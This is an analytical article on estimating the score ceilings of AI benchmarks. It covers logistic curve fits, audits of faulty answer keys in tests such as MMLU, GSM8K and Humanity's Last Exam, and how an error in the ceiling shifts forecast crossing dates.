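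Multiple-choice questions make the ceiling even harder to estimate. With a floor c, the same derivation holds for p − c and d − c, so only the part of the score above chance counts. At a score of 0.5 on four-option questions, curves with ceilings of 1 and 0.9 differ by about 1.2 points. GPQA Diamond has 198 such questions, so the binomial standard error at that score is 3.6 points. Epoch AI reports standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points for its own runs of several models on this benchmark.

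### How close to the ceiling the scores must come

The sensitivity of the score to the ceiling is the derivative

∂p/∂d = σ(k(t − t0))

With a floor of 0, the derivative of the score p with respect to the ceiling d is p/d, the share of the ceiling that systems have reached. Raising d by 0.1 therefore raises the score by half a percentage point when systems are at 5 percent of the ceiling, and by 9.5 points when they are at 95 percent.

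That derivative holds the midpoint fixed. If the midpoint instead moves with the ceiling to keep the early trend A the same, the reciprocal formula gives a sensitivity of σ². When the curve is at 5 percent of its ceiling, the half-point change shrinks to 0.025 points.

Suppose early scores have already determined A and k perfectly, the true ceiling is 0.9, and a forecaster obtains one more score on 300 questions. The standard error of the estimated ceiling is then the sampling error of that score divided by σ².

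| Share of the ceiling reached | Score | Sampling error of the score | Standard error of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.017 | 1.65 |
| 30% | 0.270 | 0.026 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.450 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.720 | 0.026 | 0.04 |
| 95% | 0.855 | 0.020 | 0.02 |

At 10 percent of the ceiling, the standard error of the estimated ceiling is larger than the whole range from 0 to 1. Even at the halfway point, a forecaster could not distinguish a ceiling of 0.9 from one of 1. A forecaster would need about 160 independent scores at 30 percent of the ceiling to match the precision of a single score at 95 percent, and more in practice, because A and k are not known exactly.

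Evaluators tend to stop testing just when scores become informative about the ceiling, because they run benchmarks to measure ability and scores near the top measure it poorly. *The Benchmark Ceiling* describes how researchers move to a harder benchmark once few questions still separate the models, as they did from GLUE to SuperGLUE. Vals AI, for example, has archived its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard because performance has saturated, and it no longer runs the benchmark on new releases.

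### Many models, one set of questions

By the time a benchmark is retired, dozens of models may have scores near the plateau. Averaging these scores to estimate d reduces only the noise that differs from model to model, such as a chance mistake in one run. If that noise has variance s² for each model, the noise in the average of M models' scores has variance s²/M.

Averaging scores across models does not remove errors that come from the questions, because every model answers the same ones. If all current systems fail the same six valid but very hard questions on GPQA Diamond, each system's score is 3 points lower, and so is the average of 50 models. Adding more models makes the estimate of the plateau more precise but does not bring it closer to the ceiling.

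A wrong answer key also affects every model, and in this case the shared loss is part of the ceiling, but only for that particular set of questions. Suppose a 198-question test is drawn from a stock in which one key in ten is wrong. The number of wrong keys in the test has a standard deviation of 4.2, or 2.1 points of score. Even testing a thousand models at the plateau would not show whether the test has fewer wrong keys than expected. This matters to a forecaster who applies the estimate to a revised version of the test or to a new one from the same source.

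The Vals AI results show that averaging the top scores can give a misleading estimate of the ceiling. On September 1, 2026, the eleven leading models scored between 93.18 and 95.45 percent, a range of about four and a half questions, and their mean was 94.0. If the eleven scores were independent estimates of the ceiling, each with a textbook standard error of 1.7 points, the mean would have a standard error of 0.5 points and a 95 percent interval of 93 to 95 percent. Yet GPT-6 Astra, which is not among those eleven, scored 96.3 percent according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. The two companies use different test procedures, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, the narrow interval described the scores those eleven models had reached rather than the ceiling, and choosing the top eleven from a ranked list of 138 itself made the scores look tightly grouped.

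### Slowdowns and hard questions

Forecasters can identify the ceiling from a logistic trend only by assuming that ability grows at a constant rate. Without that assumption, any ceiling d above the highest score fits the data perfectly, because a forecaster can set ability to logit(p/d) for each score p.

Consider an invented benchmark with a floor of 0 and yearly record scores of 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.93.

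| Period | Change in score | Growth in ability if d = 1 | Growth in ability if d = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 to 2 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.62 |
| Year 2 to 3 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.37 |
| Year 3 to 4 | 0.90 to 0.93 | 0.39 | 1.42 |

If the ceiling is 0.94, ability grows at a fairly steady rate of about 1.5 units a year, and nearly all the attainable points on the benchmark have been gained. If the ceiling is 1, seven points remain, but ability growth has slowed to less than a third of its earlier rate. A standard logistic fit would favour 0.94 because the model assumes steady growth. The same trade-off between ceiling and growth rate affects ceilings fitted to measures without a maximum score, such as the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete.

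If the systems that stalled at 0.93 kept improving at the usual rate on other benchmarks, a general slowdown probably doesn't explain the stall. The remaining questions could still be valid but much harder than the rest.

A spread of difficulties can push the fitted ceiling in either direction. *CurveShift* provides realistic numbers for LiveCodeBench, whose 1,055 competitive programming problems were labelled easy, medium or hard by people before any model attempted them. Across 66 models, the pooled success rates were 83 percent on the easy problems, 45 percent on the medium ones and 18 percent on the hard ones. Suppose that a single system had these three rates, that every answer key is right, and that the system's ability then rises twice by 1.5 units on the logit scale. Its overall score goes from 0.48 to 0.74 to 0.91. The only logistic curve with a floor of 0 that passes through those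 three scores at equal intervals has a ceiling of 1.04. The fitted ceiling is too high because the mixture of difficulties makes the climb longer and straighter than a single logistic with a ceiling of 1.

A separate group of very hard questions has the opposite effect. Suppose nine-tenths of the questions are equally difficult and the other tenth are 6 units harder. Over the same two steps, the score rises from 0.45 to 0.74 to 0.86, and the logistic curve through those scores has a ceiling of 0.91. In both cases the curve fits the scores exactly, but the true ceiling is 1.

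*CurveShift* also found evidence that real progress departs from a single curve. On a set of agent tasks with known human completion times, newer models seemed to make a growing share of their gains on the harder tasks. A statistical model with one rising ability and fixed task difficulties reproduced most of that pattern, because success rates on the easy tasks had little room left to rise. On LiveCodeBench, however, models released after September 2024 did better on hard problems than their easy and medium results predicted. Under the study's most conservative assumption, the gap was about 0.40 logits, the difference between solving 18 and 25 percent of the hard problems. A forecaster who had treated those problems as out of reach would have set the ceiling too low, at least for competitive programming, the only field where the study could isolate the effect.

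### What saturation indices measure

Researchers have also tried to detect plateaus without fitting a curve. Akhtar and colleagues built an index from the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark, s1 and s5:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s1 − s5)/SE

Here SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is near 1 when the leading models are too close together to tell apart, and falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows. The 29 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues counted as saturated had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9, which the researchers class as very high.

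The index depends heavily on how the number of questions enters the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, then counts as if it had 14. With the Vals AI scores of 95.45 percent for first place and 93.94 percent for fifth, the index is 0.97, or very high saturation. Using all 198 questions lowers it to 0.64, or moderate saturation. In the study's sensitivity check, the same change left only 18 percent of benchmarks in their original category, although the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar.

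The index also does not measure how high the scores are. If the five leading models on a 200-question benchmark scored between 43 and 45 percent, the index would be 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues would call this stagnation, and note that the scores may spread out again when a new kind of model arrives.

The index does not show what caused a plateau, but benchmark errors are one possible cause. The 40 benchmarks with documented quality problems, such as wrong labels and leaked test data, were more often saturated than the other 20. They were also older, with an average age of 51.5 months against 30.9. The flaws may have stopped scores from rising, or age may explain both patterns, because developers had more time to improve their scores on older benchmarks and critics had more time to find faults in them. Flawed grading has held down scores in some cases. Akhtar and colleagues cite the coding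 benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where some tests rejected working code.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) instead attributes the ceiling to the task itself. Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling as I(X;Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about the desired output Y that the prompt X removes. This share is 1 for a fully specified calculation but lower for a short story, because the prompt does not settle what a particular reader will like. Majumdar proves that no model of any size can recover information missing from the prompt.

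Majumdar applied the saturation index to benchmarks of different kinds. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks had levelled off well below the maximum, as had Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering sets with many ambiguous questions. The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern is weaker evidence than it appears, because graders of writing may rarely award full marks, and Akhtar and colleagues warn that many leaderboards omit recent models. The reliability ceiling is a share of information, not a pass rate, so a forecaster cannot use it as a value for d.

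### Ceilings fitted to MMLU, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval

Krakauer estimated the ceilings from scores up to December 2025, so they can be checked against later results. Krakauer chose among a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line by taking the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters.

| Benchmark | Data points | Chosen curve | Lead over a straight line (AIC) | Fitted ceiling | Best score since |
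|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 1.1 | 94% | 92.5%, or 98.0% on an undocumented entry |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 12.9 | 92% | 96.4% |
| HumanEval | 10 | Gompertz | 2.3 | 104% | Cannot exceed 100% |

The estimated ceiling of 92 percent for GPQA Diamond was too low. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent, and LLM Reference lists 96.4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, from a run by Epoch AI in October 2026. If the ceiling were 92 percent, about 16 of the 198 questions would be unattainable. A model that answered all the others correctly would still have to match the answer key on roughly half of those 16 to score 96 percent, while blind guessing among four options would match it on about a quarter. Models could have learned wrong keys from leaked answers, but the simpler explanation is that the ceiling is higher than 92 percent. The recent scores suggest that it is less than 4 points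 below a perfect score, rather than the 8 points estimated by the fit.

The fitted ceiling was close to the best scores at the time. In Vals AI's runs, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and GPT-5.2 both scored 91.67 percent. A logistic fit to a few points tends to put the ceiling near the best scores whenever the last scores flatten, whatever the reason.

The estimate of 94 percent for MMLU remains untested. LLM Stats' *MMLU* leaderboard, last updated in June 2026, has GPT-5 in first place with 92.5 percent, followed by o1 and GPT-4.5. All three are older than the models that lead on GPQA Diamond, so developers may have stopped reporting MMLU. Developers reported nearly all the scores on the list themselves. LLM Reference's *MMLU* page has a top entry of 98.0 percent, which would refute the estimate, but it does not record who ran the test or how.

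The evidence that MMLU had levelled off was thin. The logistic curve's AIC lead was only 1.1, so a straight line, which has no ceiling, did almost as well. AIC also penalizes complicated curves too little when there are few data points. The standard small-sample correction adds 20 to the AIC of a four-parameter curve fitted to seven points, but only 3 to that of a straight line. With that correction, the line would easily beat the logistic curve on MMLU, and the logistic curve's lead on GPQA Diamond would shrink from 12.9 to about 2. On GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems, the straight line had the lowest AIC even without the correction. Both benchmarks must still have a ceiling, because scores cannot keep rising past 100 percent.

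Krakauer describes HumanEval as not yet saturated. Its scores had not flattened enough to determine where the curve would end. The estimated ceiling also depends on the choice of curve. A Gompertz curve rises fastest at 37 percent of its ceiling and a logistic curve at 50 percent, so the Gompertz approaches its ceiling more slowly and will often give a higher one for the same scores. The two curves' AIC values differed by only 1.1 on HumanEval. Restricting the ceiling, d, to at most 1 would remove the impossible value, but an estimate that lands exactly on that limit is no better supported by the data.

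Fitting the curve to the best score to date adds another bias, because luck can raise a record but never lower it. If ten equally able models each have an independent error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be 3 points above their true level. When the models answer the same questions, their errors are less independent and the bias is smaller, but the record can still keep rising slowly after ability has stopped growing.

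High scores help rule out low ceilings, provided that the model has not learned the benchmark's mistakes. They can therefore be used to check reported error rates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the rate of invalid questions at 2 percent for the mathematics part of MMLU and 42 percent for GSM8K. If 42 percent of all GSM8K questions were invalid, the ceiling would be near 0.58, yet models have scored above 90 percent. The reported rates may instead cover only the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark, because the report's chart labels its axis "Precision@50", which normally means the share of those 50 questions that turned out to be invalid.

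### Ceilings in reinforcement-learning runs

Researchers who train their own models can collect many more points on a curve, but they face the same problem. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning, in which a model earns a reward for each puzzle it solves. They tested 36 combinations of model size and prior training, with models ranging from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

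An earlier scaling law by Khatri and colleagues describes such runs with an S-curve, in which the computation C spent on reinforcement learning takes the place of time:

R(C) = R0 + (A∞ − R0)·σ(γ(log C − log C_mid))

A∞ is the success rate that a model would approach with unlimited reinforcement learning computation. Shen and colleagues found that their data constrained A∞ only weakly, because most runs ended before the curve flattened. Only the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, came close enough to a plateau for the ceiling to be estimated. Across ten runs of that size, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. Estimating ceilings for the larger models would have required roughly ten times as much computation per run.

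All ten runs used the same puzzles, so the differences between their ceilings come from the models. Models that had learned more from the human games had higher ceilings. One run leveled off at 0.12. This real plateau is far below the benchmark's ceiling, since another model of the same size was heading for 0.47 on the same puzzles. Trends across successive AI systems can contain similar plateaus when one training method has stopped producing gains and another has not yet replaced it.

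Shen and colleagues dropped the ceiling from their main analysis and fitted a straight line to the success rate against the logarithm of computation. Their derivation shows why a short run of data cannot determine the ceiling. If R0 is 0, the local slope of the S-curve is proportional to γ·R·(1 − R/A∞), where R is the success rate and A∞ is the ceiling. At a success rate of 0.2, a curve with a ceiling of 0.4 has the same slope as one with a ceiling of 0.8 if its γ is 1.5 times as large.

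The simpler law still predicted well within the range of the data. When they left out each run in turn and predicted it from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. It rose to almost 5 points when they left out every run of the largest model and extrapolated to it from the smaller ones. They caution that the line holds only where the benchmark is not saturated. A forecaster with early scores can likewise project a short distance ahead without choosing a value for the ceiling, d, but predicting when scores will reach a threshold near the top of the scale requires a value of d from some other source.

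## Measuring the ceiling from outside the trend and rescaling scores

A forecaster can measure the ceiling d instead of fitting it to the trend. The highest score any system has reached sets a lower limit on d, and an audit of the questions sets a rough upper limit. For open-ended tasks, experts can estimate the best possible result. Audits and expert estimates do not depend on the shape of the trend, so they can help while scores are still low.

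### Scores that systems have already reached

If a system legitimately scores 93 percent on a benchmark, the ceiling is at least 93 percent. Later GPQA Diamond scores ruled out Krakauer's fitted ceiling of 92 percent in this way. This lower bound can be too high if the system made lucky guesses or had memorized incorrect answers from a leaked answer key.

The share of questions that at least one system has solved gives a tighter lower limit on the ceiling. Suppose the best system solves 176 of 200 questions, and other systems solve 10 of the 24 that it missed. Those ten questions evidently have usable answer keys, so the lower limit rises from 0.88 to 0.93.

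But lucky guesses inflate this count. If ten systems guess independently on a four-option question with a wrong key, the chance that at least one matches the key is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94 percent. With enough systems, nearly every multiple-choice question will look solvable. The count is more useful for questions with long numerical answers or for hacking challenges, where a blind guess almost never succeeds.

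### From an error rate to a ceiling

In an audit, reviewers check the questions and report the error rate e, the share with a wrong key, a fatal ambiguity or a broken grader. The ceiling is then

d = (1 − e)·r + e·m

Here r is the rate at which the grader accepts a very able system's answers to valid questions, and m is the rate at which that system matches the answer key on faulty questions. If e = 0.10, r = 0.99 and m = 0.30, the ceiling is 0.891 + 0.030 = 0.921. The simpler formula 1 − e, which assumes r = 1 and m = 0, gives 0.90.

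The value of m depends on the fault. Like the ceiling of a single question, it is near 0 when the answer key is wrong and about 0.5 when two options are equally good. It may be close to 1 when a question omits a detail that nearly everyone would fill in the same way.

The simpler formula is too low whenever e·m is greater than (1 − e)(1 − r), which happens when a system gains more points on faulty questions than it loses on valid ones. With r = 0.99, m must exceed 0.014 for this to happen at an error rate of 42 percent, and 0.49 at an error rate of 2 percent. The simpler formula therefore tends to underestimate the ceiling of a badly flawed benchmark and may slightly overestimate that of a nearly clean one.

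### How often systems match faulty keys

For example, several models have scored above 1 − e on MMLU's virology questions. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 experts checked 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 chosen at random from each of 57 subjects. They found faults in 57 percent of the virology sample, so 1 − e is 0.43, but the models scored about 0.60 on virology.

One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.91 on the valid questions alone. Those would contribute 0.43 × 0.91 = 0.39 to its total of 0.60, leaving 0.21 from the faulty ones, which implies an m of about 0.21 / 0.57 = 0.37. The estimate is rough because the 0.60 comes from a separate leaderboard and may cover more virology questions than the experts checked.

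Ambiguous questions probably can't explain all of those matches. About 33 of the 57 faulty questions had a wrong key, and the other 24 had faults such as unclear wording or several correct options. For all the matches to come from those 24, the model would have had to match the key on 21 of them. More likely, it also matched some of the wrong keys, either because they coincide with common misconceptions or because it had seen them in training. Gema and colleagues suspected memorisation in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on valid ones.

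Gema and colleagues estimated an error rate of 6.49 percent for MMLU as a whole. The simpler formula gives a ceiling of 0.935, close to Krakauer's fitted 94 percent. If m were 0.37 and r were 1, the ceiling would be 0.96.

The gap is larger on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) built "platinum" versions of 15 older benchmarks by removing or correcting faulty questions. They gave each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. Of 300 sampled GSM8K questions, they removed 26 and relabelled one, a total of 9 percent, though their introduction gives the rate as 5 percent. At 9 percent, the simpler formula would put the ceiling at 0.91, but leading models already scored about 0.95 on the benchmark.

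Those faults lowered the models' scores only slightly. On average, the models missed 10.1 of the original 300 questions and 5.2 of the cleaned set. The 27 faulty questions therefore account for about five of the mistakes, so m was about 0.82 and the ceiling is about 0.98. On SVAMP, another set of simple word problems, 30 of 300 questions were faulty, and the average number of mistakes fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after cleaning, which gives an m of about 0.52 and a ceiling of about 0.95.

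A model can match the answer key even on a faulty question. One GSM8K problem begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls", but a model can still guess which number its author meant.

Such matches are rarer on Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, many of which call for a free-form answer. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check and repair the benchmark. Seven models matched the original key on 8 to 20 percent of the questions whose wording or answer needed revision, and answered 43 to 52 percent of those questions correctly after the repairs.

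All these values of m come from existing models, but the formula requires the value for a far more capable system. Such a system might be better at guessing what a careless author meant, which would raise m, but it might also share fewer of the author's misconceptions, which would lower m.

### Errors that reviewers miss

An audit gives an upper limit on the ceiling because reviewers overlook errors. If they catch a share s of the faulty questions and never flag a valid one, they will report an error rate of s·e. Suppose 42 percent of a benchmark's questions are faulty, the share Epoch AI found in FrontierMath, and a reviewer catches one error in six. The reported rate is then 7 percent. With r = 1 and m = 0, a forecaster who trusts that figure will set the ceiling at 0.93 when it is really 0.58.

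A reported error rate of 7 percent could just as well come from a true rate of 7 percent with perfect reviewers or 14 percent with reviewers who catch half of the errors. False alarms raise the reported rate. If reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors but also flag 10 percent of the valid questions, they will report about 14 percent on a benchmark whose true rate is 6 percent.

Automated checks can miss most flawed questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared several automated warning signs with the judgments of the MMLU experts on 373 questions. The signs caught between two and four of the nine questions the experts had found flawed. Gema and colleagues asked language models to find the errors directly. Claude 3 Opus caught 84 percent of the errors when given passages retrieved from a large collection of web text, but most of the questions it flagged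 were sound.

Human reviewers are more reliable in some subjects than in others. Gema and colleagues measured agreement among three reviewers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question was faulty at all was 1.0 in formal logic but only 0.67 in virology. In high-school mathematics, Vendrow and colleagues reviewed 100 of the same questions as the MMLU experts and disagreed with them about one, where an expert had replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

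Two independent reviews of the same questions can be used to estimate how many faulty questions both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faulty questions, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's 20, which suggests a sensitivity of 0.5 and a total of 15/0.5 = 30 faulty questions. Together they found 25, so about five remain. The true total is probably higher, because both reviewers tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

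Vendrow and colleagues note that their counts are lower bounds, since they did not inspect questions on which every model matched the key. The omission matters less for the ceiling than for the error rate. A faulty question on which every model matches the key has an m near 1, so it doesn't lower the ceiling unless later systems detect the fault and stop giving the keyed answer.

### Error rates of widely used tests

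Auditors have found error rates from under 1 percent to more than half. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes the developers' audit of 15 Arabic test sets. Like Vendrow and colleagues, the developers checked only questions that at least one strong model had missed. They removed 5.3 percent of all the questions, with the share ranging from 0.6 percent of a test on culture to 18.2 percent of MedAraBench, a medical test. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) describes an audit of 1,682 multiple-choice questions about software, in which the auditors ran code and inspected the underlying projects where necessary. In 43.2 percent of the questions, the answer marked correct was wrong or was not the only correct one. Some questions listed the same answer twice and accepted only one copy.

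The error rate of Humanity's Last Exam depends heavily on the standard that reviewers apply. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit in which the research company FutureHouse checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30 percent of the answers and supported about 50 percent. The remaining 20 percent depended on interpretation. The exam's organisers then reviewed a biology, chemistry and health subset and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers, or 25 percent if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question.

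Zhai and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions on the exam. They verified 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revised questions had errors only in the written explanation, which graders ignore, so those errors don't affect the ceiling. The models' gains give a better estimate of the share of questions with errors that do. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 38.0 points on the questions with a revised wording or answer and 9.95 points on the full text-only set, which suggests that those questions made up about 26 percent of the set.

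With r = 1 and m = 0.2, the ceiling is about 0.79 if all the uncertain questions are valid and about 0.57 if they are all faulty. Even the higher value could be too low, because some revisions only fixed notation that a capable system might have interpreted correctly anyway.

The way Phan and colleagues selected questions probably raised the exam's error rate. They accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the keyed answer, and models nearly always fail when the key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models solve 80 percent of the valid ones. The filter removes 760 valid questions and leaves 190, along with nearly all of the 50 bad ones, so the error rate rises from 5 to about 21 percent. Expert reviewers then have to find the bad questions, but the exam's reviewers did not need to verify the full reasoning behind an answer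 if that would take more than five minutes.

| Test | Questions audited | Share faulty | 1 − e | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 | 6.5% | 0.94 | Gema and colleagues |
| MMLU, virology only | 100 | 57% | 0.43 | Gema and colleagues |
| GSM8K | 300 | 9% | 0.91 | Vendrow and colleagues |
| SVAMP | 300 | 10% | 0.90 | Vendrow and colleagues |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 15% | 0.85 | Vendrow and colleagues |
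| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | 321 | about 30% | 0.70 | Ríos |
| 15 Arabic test sets | 69,168 | 5.3% | 0.95 | *Jais 3* |
| APTBench, software questions | 1,682 | 43% | 0.57 | *Before They Can Solve* |

### Tests of biological and cyber risk

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities often rely on more specialised tests. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. LAB-Bench covers practical biology research, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that arise in virology laboratories. WMDP appears to have no published audit comparable to the expert review of MMLU.

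Without an error rate for a test, a forecaster has to reason from related tests. Error rates for the biological and medical tests above range from about 18 percent for MedAraBench to 57 percent for MMLU virology, which is too wide a range to settle a ceiling. The virology figure also may not apply to other tests. Gema and colleagues suspect that many of its wrong answer keys came from errors in extracting questions from a textbook, which experts writing new questions would not make.

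A small audit would narrow the range considerably. If experts check 100 randomly chosen questions and find 10 faulty, the standard error of the estimated share of faulty questions is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points. In the earlier example, estimating the ceiling from a single score halfway to it left a standard error of 11 points, even with the early trend known perfectly. The audit's real uncertainty would be larger than 3 points because experts would miss some faulty questions and flag some sound ones, but they could do the audit before any system scored well.

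Claude Mythos Preview got a perfect score on the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic could run. If the model did not retrieve leaked solutions, the ceiling for the full set of 40 is at least 35/40, or 0.875, even if the other five challenges are all broken.

### Expert estimates for open-ended tasks

An error rate can't determine the ceiling when the score has no natural maximum. On RE-Bench, a system can keep improving its result until it reaches some practical limit, such as the shortest possible running time for a program, so Pimpale and colleagues relied on expert estimates for their ceiling of 1.67.

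With that ceiling, human-level performance (a score of 1) is 60 percent of the way to the top. It would be 77 percent of the way if the true ceiling were 1.3, and 40 percent if it were 2.5. Experts may estimate the ceiling too low because they overlook a better method, or too high because they expect one that turns out not to work. If a system beats their estimate on a task, the estimate was too low, but scores below the estimate don't show that it was too high.

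An average ceiling can also hide large differences between tasks. If six tasks top out at 1.3 and a seventh at 3.9, the average ceiling is 1.67. Systems could reach the ceiling on those six tasks while their average score was still far below 1.67, and all further progress would come from the seventh. A single S-curve would probably describe that trend poorly.

### Rescaling the scores

Once a forecaster has a value for the ceiling d, they can calculate the rescaled score as (p − c)/(d − c). In the example with d = 0.921, if the test has four options per question, then c = 0.25 and a published score of 0.80 becomes 0.55/0.671, or 0.82. With d = 1, it would be 0.73. A rescaled threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a published score of 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.671, or 0.854.

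Faulty keys do not change the floor in this example, because a system that guesses at random picks the keyed option a quarter of the time whether or not that option is correct.

Rescaling also magnifies noise. On 200 questions, a score of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.028, and dividing by 0.671 raises it to 0.042. If a rescaled score is above 1 by more than noise can explain, the assumed ceiling is too low. For instance, a GSM8K score of 0.95 divided by an assumed ceiling of 0.91 gives 1.04.

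Dividing by 1 − e can overcorrect even when the result looks plausible. GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the original text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam. With an error rate of 26 percent, the rescaled score is 45 percent, but Zhai and colleagues' figures imply that it answered only about 40 percent of the valid questions correctly. The division treats all 33 points as coming from valid questions, although about 4 came from faulty ones. If auditors publish a list of the faulty questions, evaluators can avoid this problem by scoring only the others.

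Forecasters who combine many benchmarks need to choose a ceiling for each one. Ho and colleagues set the ceiling at 1 for all 38 of their benchmarks. In an appendix, they replaced their S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. The two versions fitted about equally well, explaining 86.4 and 86.8 percent of the variation in scores. Both have a ceiling of 1, so the comparison does not test whether a lower ceiling would fit better.

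Assuming too high a ceiling makes strong systems look weaker than they are. If the true ceiling is 0.9, a system that scores 0.88 has reached 98 percent of it, which corresponds to a logit of 3.8. With an assumed ceiling of 1, the logit is only 2.0. The effect on the estimates of Ho and colleagues is probably smaller, because they combined results from many benchmarks and fitted the scores instead of their logits.

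The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of that model and now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models. Before fitting the scores, Epoch AI rescales them to correct for random guessing and known error rates. The original FrontierMath had error rates of 43 percent in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40 percent in Tier 4. A score of 0.40 on Tiers 1 to 3 therefore becomes 0.40/0.57, or 0.70. If a model has scores on both the original and the corrected version of FrontierMath, the index uses only the score on the corrected version.

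This adjustment depends on how completely the benchmarks have been audited. A benchmark with no known error rate keeps a ceiling of 1, even if it has as many faulty questions as an audited one. The same published score then gives a lower ability estimate on the unaudited benchmark.

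## How a wrong ceiling shifts the forecast crossing date

Rescaled scores, audits and fitted curves all leave some error in the ceiling d. If the assumed ceiling is too high, a forecaster will expect a given published score too early, but may expect a given level of real ability too late. The forecast date can be off by a few days or more than a year, depending mainly on how close the threshold is to the ceiling.

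### The crossing date and its sensitivity

The earlier formula for the date at which a trend reaches a raw threshold T contains logit((T − c)/(d − c)). That logit is the logarithm of (T − c)/(d − c) divided by its complement, (d − T)/(d − c). The two d − c terms cancel, which leaves

t* = t0 + (1/k)·ln((T − c)/(d − T))

The ceiling now appears only in the gap d − T. Differentiating with respect to d gives the sensitivity:

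∂t*/∂d = −1/(k(d − T))

A higher ceiling gives an earlier crossing date. Raising the ceiling d by a small amount δ lifts the curve near the threshold T by δ(T − c)/(d − c), where c is the floor. The curve climbs there at k(T − c)(d − T)/(d − c) a year, so it crosses the threshold δ/(k(d − T)) years earlier. The floor cancels out, so it doesn't affect the size of the shift. When the threshold is close to the ceiling, the curve is nearly flat where it crosses, so even a tiny lift makes the date much earlier.

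With k = 1.5 per year, an error of one percentage point in the ceiling has these effects:

| Gap between threshold and ceiling | Shift in the crossing date |
|---|---|
| 30 points | 8 days |
| 20 points | 12 days |
| 10 points | 24 days |
| 5 points | 7 weeks |
| 2 points | 4 months |

On a benchmark that improves half as fast, every shift is twice as long.

The derivative is accurate only for small errors. For larger ones, moving the ceiling from d1 to d2 delays the crossing date by (1/k)·ln((d1 − T)/(d2 − T)). Suppose the true ceiling is 0.90 and the threshold is 0.85. Setting the ceiling 3 points too high makes the forecast about four months early, while setting it 3 points too low makes the forecast about seven months late. A ceiling set 5 points too low equals the threshold, so the curve never reaches the threshold.

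Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI results for the end of 2025. Some of them predicted RE-Bench scores above a ceiling of 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for its seven tasks. Pimpale and colleagues used a ceiling of 1.67. With k = 1.5, using 1.82 instead would move the crossing date for their threshold of 1 by only seven weeks, because the threshold is far below both ceilings.

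All these shifts are calculated with the slope k and the midpoint t0 fixed, but in practice both change when a forecaster refits the curve with a different ceiling.

### A worked example

An invented benchmark has a floor of 0 and wrong answer keys for a tenth of its questions. The true trend is 0.9·σ(1.5t), with t in years. A forecaster has five scores, taken every six months from t = −2 to t = 0, which for simplicity lie exactly on the true curve.

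The forecaster doesn't know about the wrong keys and fixes the ceiling at 1. An ordinary least-squares line through the logits of the five scores is −0.184 + 1.457t.

| t | Score | Logit of the score | Fitted line | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | 0.043 | −3.110 | −3.098 | 0.043 |
| −1.5 | 0.086 | −2.366 | −2.370 | 0.086 |
| −1.0 | 0.164 | −1.627 | −1.641 | 0.162 |
| −0.5 | 0.289 | −0.902 | −0.913 | 0.286 |
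| 0.0 | 0.450 | −0.201 | −0.184 | 0.454 |

The fitted line is within 0.02 of every logit and within half a point of every score. On a 300-question test, the last score would have a sampling error of 2.9 points, so the forecaster would have no reason to suspect from the fit that the ceiling is wrong.

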